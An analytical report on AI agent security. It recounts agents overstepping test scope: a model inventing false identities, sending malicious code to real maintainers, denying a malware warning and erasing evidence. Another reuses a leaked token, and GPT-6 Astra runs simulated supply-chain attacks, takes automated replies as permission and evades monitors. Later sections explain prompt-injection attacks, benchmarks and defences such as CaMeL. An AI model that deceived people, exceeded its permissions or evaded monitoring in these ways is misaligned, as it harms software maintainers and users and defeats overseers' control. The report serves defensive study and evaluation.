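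The agent invented several identities to get its change approved. It emailed both maintainers under false names and sent them five file transfers, two containing malicious code and three meant to persuade them to accept the change. It also hid instructions in a public issue for other people's coding agents to follow.

A bystander warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied this and rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence. A second account that the agent controlled claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and the first account thanked it for the "independent verification". The maintainer still rejected the change.

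The agent briefly had access to an isolated environment outside the test, where a member of the public who was suspicious of the hidden instructions had run the code. This detail comes from a diagram in the institute's technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Incident Report*. AISI says the serious attempts failed and that it has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances.

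The out-of-scope activity began on 25 July, but the institute's security team did not learn of it until the morning of 28 July, when monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because the test had no live monitoring of the agents' actions. AISI said that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant.

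### Accounts and messages left for later agents

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. The diagram Willison reproduces also mentions a fake message to the next agent saying that the pull request had been approved and only needed merging. An agent that believed this would have started from a false report, much like the orchestrators that Triedman and colleagues misled with invented errors.

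OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left where anyone could read it. That agent was presumably Mythos 5, since the institute attributed all the other out-of-scope actions to that model. Sol used the token to investigate whether a machine in the range was checking GitHub for updates. Sol also tried to recover accounts and get around request limits, and it registered accounts with outside network providers.

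Sol's other out-of-scope action was to make a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held code for attacking a known flaw in software on the range. The set-up didn't work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real outside system contacted the server.

At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes had communicated through a package proxy that the company owned and could take offline, whereas agents in the institute's test used GitHub, a public website. Deleting every virtual machine after a run would have left the agents' accounts and messages on the site for the next run, and the institute needed GitHub's help to remove them.

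### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The institute counted 19 out-of-scope actions across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

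The intervals, calculated here with Wilson's standard formula, give the range of underlying rates that fit each count reasonably well. They are wide because the samples are small. Nine runs out of 43 could come from a model that leaves the exercise in about one in nine runs or in about one in three.

The true uncertainty is wider still, because the formula assumes independent runs. As a hypothetical example, suppose four of the nine Mythos 5 runs went out of scope only because the agents found accounts left by an earlier agent. Mythos 5 would then have begun such behaviour without help in five of 39 runs, or 13 per cent. The single Sol run depended partly on another agent's token.

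If the ten runs had been distributed at random among the 78 that used Mythos 5 or Sol, the chance of Sol having at most one would be less than 2 per cent. This is some evidence of a real difference between the models. But the calculation assumes that the runs were independent and that the institute tested both models under the same conditions. The Hacker News points out that the institute's report doesn't establish the latter, and the institute doesn't present the figures as a comparison.

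Comparing 17 actions with two would be more misleading than comparing runs, because most of the 17 were part of one agent's campaign against one project. The zeros for the other five models are also weak evidence. Those models had about nine runs each on average, and a model that went out of scope in one run in five would still have a 13 per cent chance (0.8⁹) of staying in scope in all nine.

### Misconfigured prompts and missing rules

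In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards methods they would otherwise avoid. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, where agents also faced tasks they couldn't complete as intended, are consistent with this.

The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. How much it contributed is unknown, because AISI's post doesn't give the number of runs with the faulty prompt, either among the ten or among the 112 uneventful ones. If the error was equally common in both groups, it may have made no difference.

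The institute also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. It says such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training. By July it had reasons to doubt this. On 21 July, four days before the out-of-scope activity began, AISI reported in a post that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that even when models acknowledged what they had done, they often described it as allowed. The institute concedes that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

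Willison calls the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that the institute had switched off the classifiers and left the network open. That seems right about attacks on outside systems, which the institute had already seen in its cheating study. It doesn't fit a long campaign to deceive a particular maintainer, because the institute had never before seen an agent use social engineering on real people.

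### Whether Mythos 5 knew that the people were real

Anthropic confirmed that its agent had created the false identities, according to Carrier Management (2026). Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit that studies AI's dangers, told the outlet that the model acted "with apparent awareness that it was targeting a real person". The institute, however, describes the evidence as mixed and says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions had real effects.

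Believing that everything was simulated is harder to excuse here than in Irregular's tests, where Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access. In this test, the access was real and deliberate. But the agent chose the repository because it thought the repository was connected with the exercise, so it may have thought the maintainers were part of the exercise too. The agent worked to seem like two independent people, which shows that it wanted to mislead its readers but not whether it thought they were real.

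Anthropic left this incident out of its September assessment and said it planned to examine it separately. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published on 23 October, analyses why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

In August the institute said it also intended to work with METR on an independent review and was still settling its scope. No METR review appears among the posts AISI had listed by 26 October. METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents is a separate project. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people, whether copies of a model colluded and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. These questions also apply to the July runs. An outside reviewer's answers would be more credible than the institute's, because the institute designed the test,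 allowed the access and wrote the faulty prompts.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated software community

The institute next studied this kind of attack in a simulation, testing GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September. The simulation contained software projects outside the test's scope and people who reviewed proposed changes. The cyber classifiers were off again, but this time no agent could reach a live system.

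The researchers gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. In some runs, the model then proposed attacking outside software. It created false identities, made harmless contributions to gain trust and submitted malicious code, which a simulated reviewer approved. Astra also used false accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

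Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. The article does not give the number of runs. The percentages for Astra and Sol are consistent with 14 and three completed attacks in 48 runs each, though other totals are possible. With 48 runs each, the 95 per cent intervals would be about 18 to 43 per cent for Astra and 2 to 17 per cent for Sol, so the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

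The rates reflect a model's skill as well as its willingness to attack. To complete an attack, an agent has to decide to go out of scope, write code that works and persuade the reviewer, so a less capable model could score lower because it fails more often. But the institute also reports that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the two older models, which suggests that skill at completing attacks was not the only difference.

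The 29.2 per cent also applies to a model that starts with a record of failure. Mythos 5's behaviour in July makes this a sensible situation to test. But an agent doing ordinary work would seldom be in it, so a company shouldn't expect Astra to attack software suppliers in three out of ten jobs.

The researchers then tried stricter instructions, which limited the test to a list of local systems, according to Help Net Security. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. In some cases it did so even though its instructions said there was no internet connection, and its output justified the attack as harmless or not forbidden. The word "occasionally" suggests that clearer rules helped, but the size of the effect is unclear without a rate for the revised instructions. The result also weakens the explanation that the July incident happened because the instructions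 set no explicit boundary, since a model that sometimes crosses such a boundary might have done so in July too.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. The harness replied with an automated message to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Such a reply is a reasonable way to keep an unattended test moving when an agent asks which file to open first, but it is dangerous when the agent asks whether it may attack someone. Asking permission was the one respect in which Astra behaved better than the older models, and the harness could have made use of it by stopping the run or answering no.

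### OpenAI's opposite result

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, describing Astra as better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation that replayed more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff's use of Codex, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

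Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks, or about 0.06 and 0.13 per cent. Astra had fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials. Socket, which sells supply-chain security, concludes that the results support the view that Astra behaves better in the settings OpenAI tested but don't establish that it will stay within its scope everywhere.

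Both findings can be right, because a model can cause fewer problems across ordinary jobs and still be more dangerous in a rare situation, particularly if it is more capable. OpenAI's tasks came from everyday software work, where an agent rarely has a reason to attack anyone. The institute gave its agents a security task and told them that the obvious routes had failed. OpenAI's sample is closer to the intended use for a company deciding whether to let Astra edit its code, while the institute's is the relevant one for a laboratory deciding what network to connect to a hacking test.

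The institute believes OpenAI's usual safeguards are designed to block such attacks, but thinks sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed. It warns that both could become less reliable as models improve. The system card supports the concern about monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to.

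### What live and simulated tests can establish

The July incident is the better evidence about the outside world because real people read the agent's messages, and one of them refused its code. The incident also showed that agents would leave accounts on a public website and that a competitor's model would pick them up, which a planned experiment might have missed.

Nobody can responsibly repeat the test to measure how often a maintainer would be fooled. The runs affected one another, some prompts were faulty, and a maintainer's refusal ended the main attack before anyone could see whether the altered program would have reached users. One refusal is also weak evidence about maintainers in general, and this maintainer had the benefit of a bystander's public warning.

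In the simulation, the researchers could repeat the attack, let it run to the end, compare three models and change the instructions. This makes the difference between Astra and Sol more informative than the difference between Mythos 5 and Sol in July. The simulated reviewer is the weak point, because Astra would complete fewer attacks against real projects if real reviewers are harder to fool, and might complete more if they are overworked or careless.

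The institute considers the main limitation to be simulation awareness, meaning that a model may change its behaviour when it notices signs that its surroundings are artificial. This could bias the results in either direction, since a model might behave well because it suspects a test, or attack freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The institute says only that it is "possible" Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. A simulation modelled on an earlier incident also tests for a kind of failure that researchers already know about, and the institute describes finding new kinds as an open problem.

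In December 2026 the institute reported results from a later test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while Sol never succeeded. The institute kept internet access off throughout. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models built or repaired their own tools. At least some tests of advanced hacking skill therefore don't need an open connection, which bears on the institute's original reason for allowing one.

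Zero Energy also had a configuration error. A fault in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without breaking into the outer computers, which the researchers had intended them to do first. This made the challenge easier and the scores harder to interpret. The network was also small, with no security staff to respond to the attack and none of the cloud services that most companies use. Because the internet was off, the router fault helped the models only within the simulation.

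## What testing parts separately catches and misses

A company that connects an agent to its mail and files may have good test results for every part. The model's developer has measured how often the model follows injected instructions, the makers of the connectors have looked for the usual flaws, and a security team has tried to break out of the sandbox. The assembled system could still leak a private file to an outsider, because a leak depends on the whole path the file takes, and a test of one part covers only one step on that path.

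### Three acceptable tools and a leak

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) provides a simple counterexample. The invented invoice assistant had all three parts of the trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out. Its file search returned only files the employee was entitled to read, its invoice tool displayed invoices accurately, and its mail tool delivered messages to the address the agent supplied. Each tool would pass a separate test, yet together they let a stranger use an invoice to have company files sent to them. Testing the tools in pairs would not reveal the leak either, because it requires all three.

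An agent can also get all three properties from one or two tools. A tool that reads email usually exposes the agent to both private data and text written by strangers. Willison describes a GitHub connector that had all three because it could read public issues, read private code and publish changes. Counting an agent's tools is therefore a poor way to judge the danger.

Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had found such leaks between April 2023 and June 2025, including several from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. That fix requires one vendor to control the whole combination. A user who connects one company's file tool to another company's mail tool creates a system that neither company has tested. Willison advises such users to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts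 filters advertised as catching 95 per cent of attacks, because he considers that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security.

### When four layers act as one

Companies often respond to unreliable controls by adding more of them. Suppose an attack must get past four controls that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail once in 10,000 attempts (0.1⁴). An attacker who can send 1,000 emails still has about a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰).

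Independence between controls is a strong assumption. If all four controls trust the same credential, and the attacker has a working copy in one attempt out of ten, all four fail together one time in ten. In an intermediate case, one attempt in 100 involves a shared weakness that defeats every control, and all other failures are independent. Each control can still fail one time in ten overall, but all four fail together about once in 100 attempts.

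| How the controls fail | Each control alone | All four together | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| Shared weakness in 1 attempt in 100, otherwise independently | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |
| Always together | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | practically certain |

Testing each control separately would give the same result in every row. To tell the rows apart, a tester has to run the same attacks against all four controls at once, or find out what the controls have in common. At OpenAI, many sandboxes shared one proxy and one credential. Models can share weaknesses too. A monitor at Anthropic missed most of what Mythos 5 did because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

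The calculation also treats attempts as random draws, but attackers learn from their failures. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks against each defence, reports that a fixed set of attacks succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. Any defence tested with those attacks on that model would have looked nearly perfect. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more often, including against some designs that restrict the system around the model.

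Adding a control can also reopen a route that another control had closed. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026), a small study of one model, combined a sandbox without network access with a guard that checked each proposed request. The sandbox prevented leaks but also blocked the status reports the agent was supposed to send. The researchers then added a program outside the sandbox to send any request the guard approved. This let the reports through again, but it also let secrets out because the guard checked where a request was going and ignored what it contained.

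### What the b3 benchmark measures

Component tests are still useful because the developer knows which tool to repair when one fails. After a failed end-to-end test, someone still has to work out which of many connections to change. Component tests are also easy to repeat, and evaluators can run exactly the same test on many products.

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, used these advantages to compare models. Their benchmark, b3, isolates a single decision by the model. Because the harness sends the model its whole context at every step, the researchers can reconstruct the context at the moment an attacker's text arrives and send it to any model, without building the rest of the agent. Each test case, which they call a threat snapshot, consists of the context, the point where the attack is inserted and a rule that scores the model's output from 0 to 1.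 In their example of a coding assistant, the attack is in a file of project rules, and the score depends on whether the model adds a malicious package to the code.

The benchmark has ten applications, each with three levels of defence, making 30 snapshots. The basic level has few security instructions. The second has stricter instructions and, where relevant, more ordinary material in the context. The third is the basic level plus a check in which the same model judges the exchange.

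To collect strong attacks, the researchers turned the snapshots into an online game. Its 947 players submitted 194,331 different attacks on seven models, and 10,935 of them succeeded. The researchers tried the successful attacks again on all seven models and kept the 210 that scored highest on average, 21 for each application. They then ran each application's 21 attacks five times at every level, which comes to 3,150 attempts per model. A model's vulnerability score is the average:

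V = (1 ÷ (30 × 21 × 5)) × Σ s

Here s is the score of one attempt, and a lower V is better.

Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning switched on had the best result among 34 models. Reasoning helped most models but made the smallest ones worse. Larger models were not noticeably more secure than smaller ones from the same family. Newer and more capable models tended to do better, but the two most capable ranked only eighth and fourteenth. Models with private weights did better than openly available ones, but that comparison is uneven because developers often run extra filters around private models.

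The 210 selected attacks scored 0.56 on average, compared with 0.18 for the publicly released attacks. The researchers withheld the strongest ones to prevent misuse and to make it harder for developers to train for the test. A company that uses only the public set therefore runs a much easier test than the one behind the published ranking.

Bazinska and colleagues argue that a model that is weak in a single step will also be weak in a longer task. That seems right about the model, but a system with a weak model can still be safe if its mail tool accepts only approved addresses. A good score doesn't make a system secure either. Every b3 test begins with the hostile text already in the context and ends with the model's output, so b3 can't estimate how often a search would find that text or what other software would do with the output. The researchers list this among their limitations and call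 for work on how attacks spread beyond a single step.

Testing parts separately can understate the risk, as when a group of agents carried out an action that one of its members had refused. It can also overstate the risk if testers leave out safeguards that the finished product would have. OpenAI's agents, for example, compromised outside systems far less often with the production harness than with generic research instructions.

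### Too many paths to try

Testing the assembled system avoids these problems, but the number of tool combinations to test grows quickly. With 20 tools, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered chains of three different tools. Trying 20 attacks on each chain, with five runs per attack, would take 684,000 runs. With 50 tools, about the average in the applications that ChainFuzzer examined, there are 117,600 such chains. These totals leave out longer chains, repeated use of a tool, and any memory carried over from earlier sessions.

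Most of these tool chains would never occur in a realistic task, so testers need a way to choose which ones to test. ChainFuzzer worked backwards from dangerous tools, and 83 per cent of the vulnerabilities it confirmed needed more than one tool. Newer methods also account for known weaknesses and the defences an attack would meet.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented AgentLens in November in the paper *AGENTLENS*. AgentLens first draws a graph of an agent's code. The nodes are components, such as the part that calls the model or runs a command, and the edges show which component calls another or passes data to it. AgentLens then labels nodes with possible weaknesses, which it takes from public vulnerability databases and its own scan of the code. It also marks defences, such as input filters and requests for human approval.

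Next, the program searches for paths from entry points for outside text to potentially harmful operations. It discards duplicates and uses a language model to write a test for each remaining path. Many operations become reachable only partway through a job, so the test can be a conversation of up to five turns. AgentLens runs the real agent with its defences on and counts a vulnerability only if the run produces a security violation. Experts then check the findings by hand.

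The researchers applied AgentLens to five open-source coding agents, including Cline. It marked 535 nodes as possibly weak, reduced them to 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities. Twelve of these now have entries in the public register of security flaws. The process took about 40 minutes per agent.

Lv and colleagues also compared AgentLens with two earlier programs. AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, and Agent Audit analyzes an agent's code without running it.

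| Agent tested | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Agent Audit's result on Langflow shows why possible weaknesses need to be tested in the running system. For example, Agent Audit flagged harmless dummy keys in test files as exposed credentials. On Aider, AgentFuzz generated 30 test messages, but none reached its target function.

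A flaw in Aider shows what AgentLens can add. One component passed on a web address and another fetched it, but neither checked its destination. A README file could therefore lead Aider to request an internal address that outsiders should not be able to reach. Aider asked the user to confirm the request, but this step did not check the address. In the test, the user's instruction also asked Aider to fetch the address, so the attack needed some cooperation from the user.

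Some of the 44 vulnerabilities involve only one weakness. Paths in Goose contained 3.8 weak nodes on average, compared with one in MetaGPT and barely more than one in Cline. A good test of a single component might have found many of the vulnerabilities in MetaGPT and Cline. The graph's advantage in those cases was in helping to show whether an attacker could reach the weak part.

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities AgentLens missed in the five agents. On a separate set of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, it found 15 and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model inside AgentLens, found at most two of the 20 without the graph and the other steps. The model may have seen public descriptions of these flaws during training, but that evidently wasn't enough for it to find most of them.

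A graph also covers only the connections its makers include. Cline's issue-sorting and release jobs shared a cache on GitHub's servers, which a graph of the agent's own code would not have shown.

### Simulated offices and combined attacks

In May, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced simulated versions of more than 50 widely used services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, so that an agent could work across several of them as it would in an office. The platform covers 14 fields of work. Its benchmark has 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks and the rest are ordinary jobs that show whether an agent is still useful.

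A separate AI agent writes the attacks and chooses whether to place each one in the user's message, a tool's description, a skill or material in one of the services. If an attack fails, the agent tries another. A program checks whether an attack succeeded from the state of the simulated services, for example whether a payment went out.

Combined attacks worked particularly well. In one, entries in the user's email, chat and calendar each looked like an ordinary chore. By following them all, the agent changed the user's emergency contact and sent the new contact money. A filter that inspected each entry separately would probably have let them all through.

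Third-party attacks succeeded most often against agents built with Google's development kit, at 55.7 per cent. When the user was the attacker, the highest rate was 59.6 per cent, for OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attacks still succeeded about 25 per cent of the time against Claude Code, the most resistant agent. The researchers had optimised and reviewed the attacks, so these rates don't predict how often an ordinary malicious email would work.

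The tests also showed that agents built with Google's and OpenAI's kits frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it, so a tester who read only the final message would have recorded a refusal. Chen and colleagues think this happens because these agents call several tools in one batch, before considering the consequences of each call.

Chen and colleagues report that building such a platform took more than 16,000 hours of expert work over 20 months and $120,000 in fees for using models. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to automate more of the work in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*. Their system, VERA, collects risks, attack methods and environments from research papers and combines them into test cases. For each pair of risk and attack method, it samples ten environments and keeps those in which the harm is possible. The resulting benchmark has 1,600 cases.

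VERA's attacks on four widely used agents succeeded 93.9 per cent of the time on average in its harshest setting, where the attacker controls the user's messages and some of the results tools return, and can change tactics during the conversation. Few real attackers have that much control, so the figure is better evidence that these agents depend on trustworthy users and tools than that an outsider could take them over at will.

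### Meta's Rule of Two

If no one can test every combination, designers can forbid the dangerous ones. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, applies this idea to prompt injection. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

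If a task requires all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. A company with an email assistant could accept mail only from trusted senders (removing A), keep private data out of the assistant's reach (removing B), or have a person read any draft to an unapproved recipient before the assistant sends it (limiting C).

Meta's rule is broader than one based on the lethal trifecta, because B covers access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and C covers making changes as well as sending messages. It would apply to an assistant that reads strangers' invoices and can alter the company's build server, even if the assistant could not send data out.

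Under this rule, the agent becomes less useful or needs more supervision. For example, an email assistant that ignores unfamiliar senders can't answer new customers. Meta concedes that the rule won't fit some valuable uses, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive. It also warns that users may approve requests without thinking. The Frontier Model Forum shares this concern and suggests that some forms of approval may create only the illusion of oversight. It considers reviewing every output impractical where many agents work in parallel.

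The rule also covers only one session at a time, but a planted memory such as MemGhost's takes effect in a later one, when the agent may seem to lack property A. To apply the rule safely, a company would have to treat stored memory as untrustworthy unless it knew where each note came from.

The rule also permits some harmful behaviour. An agent without private data can still pass a worm to other agents or fill in forms on other people's websites. The rule addresses only prompt injection, so it wouldn't have covered Mythos 5's decision to publish a malicious package. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to limits on permissions and doesn't claim that following it makes an agent secure.

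### CaMeL and the cost of a fixed plan

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets an agent have all three properties but controls how data moves between them. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes its parts. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its origin and checks the company's policies before each tool call.

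If an employee asks the invoice assistant to email an invoice's total to the accounts department, the privileged model writes a program that opens the invoice, gets the total from the quarantined model and sends it. A malicious passage in the invoice can make the total wrong, but it can't add a search of the company's files, because the privileged model never reads the passage. If the employee asks the assistant to reply to the address on the invoice, the attacker can influence who receives the message. A policy can then block the assistant from sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted document.

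CaMeL's protection depends on its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that many attacks succeeded when CaMeL was tested without them. With the policies on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary widely. Singh and Srinivasa report that in the original evaluation, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) called this "comparable task performance". But when *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, although none of 629 attacks succeeded. That result may be unusually low, because SecureClaw is a competing design and its developers had to adapt CaMeL for the comparison.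 *AutoDojo* also found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but that it reduced usefulness the most on four of five models.

The results depend heavily on the model, which has to write a complete program before it sees the data. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 usually wrote the steps for retrieving information but stopped before those that would finish the user's task. Both the attack and the task therefore failed. An agent that did nothing would have had the same perfect security score, so evaluations need to report attack success rates alongside the share of ordinary tasks completed.

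CaMeL has other drawbacks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted it for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and reported token use of 1.88 times that of an undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL for relying on a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

### Secure agents in an insecure group

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to an individual agent's plan, so it also provides a strict test of whether what holds for each part holds for the whole system. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* whether the guarantee still holds when several such agents work together.

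Agents that are each protected by CaMeL can still leak data when they are connected. In one demonstration, an orchestrator asked a database agent for information about job applicants and told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a malicious instruction, but neither the database agent nor the orchestrator changed its plan, as CaMeL guarantees. However, the orchestrator included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and wrote a plan with an extra step that emailed the data to an outsider. Each agent had followed a plan based only on input it treated as trusted.

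Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general version of this result for systems in which agents call other agents as tools. Suppose a tool returns untrusted text, and a user's request can lead one agent to use that text in its instructions to another. The second agent's plan then depends on the text, so the system as a whole lacks the guarantee that each agent has on its own.

One remedy changes the connection between the agents. Each message has two parts, an instruction and a set of data values, and the receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. This rule, called multi-CaMeL, extends the guarantee to the group.

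The researchers tested the designs on five models, with 949 attacks per model and design. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents used the gap between them. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5, even with no added defence. The researchers point out that, because the attacks were fixed, this doesn't mean GPT-5.5 would resist an attacker who adapted.

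In a separate test of ordinary industrial tasks, most of the drop in completion rate came from protecting the individual agents. That protection lowered the rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Securing the connections between agents with Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average.

Testing parts separately can be enough if testers write down the assumptions made about each part's inputs and verify that the parts before it meet them. They can then reason about the whole system without trying every path. In this case, each agent's guarantee depended on its instructions coming from a trusted source, but nobody had checked this where one agent wrote instructions for another.

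### What official guidance asks for

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents that it wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. According to a passage quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods and standards mature. The agencies recommend putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency gains.

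Besides checking whether an agent resists an attack, testers can assume that it has failed and measure how far the damage spreads, how soon someone notices and whether the company can undo it. For the invoice assistant, they could send a decoy file to an outside address and time how long the security team takes to cancel the assistant's credential.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), published a month after the Hugging Face break-in, notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. Testers could also check for this gap by giving an agent a working credential and having it attempt something outside its task. If the receiving system allows the action, the company is relying on the model's judgement alone to prevent it.

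There is still no standard way to test an agent end to end. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in June that many agent security problems lack agreed benchmarks or methods for simulating attackers, and called for broader test suites and better automated attacks. Until those exist, two companies can both report end-to-end tests even if one traced the effects into its build server and the other traced them only as far as the agent's reply.
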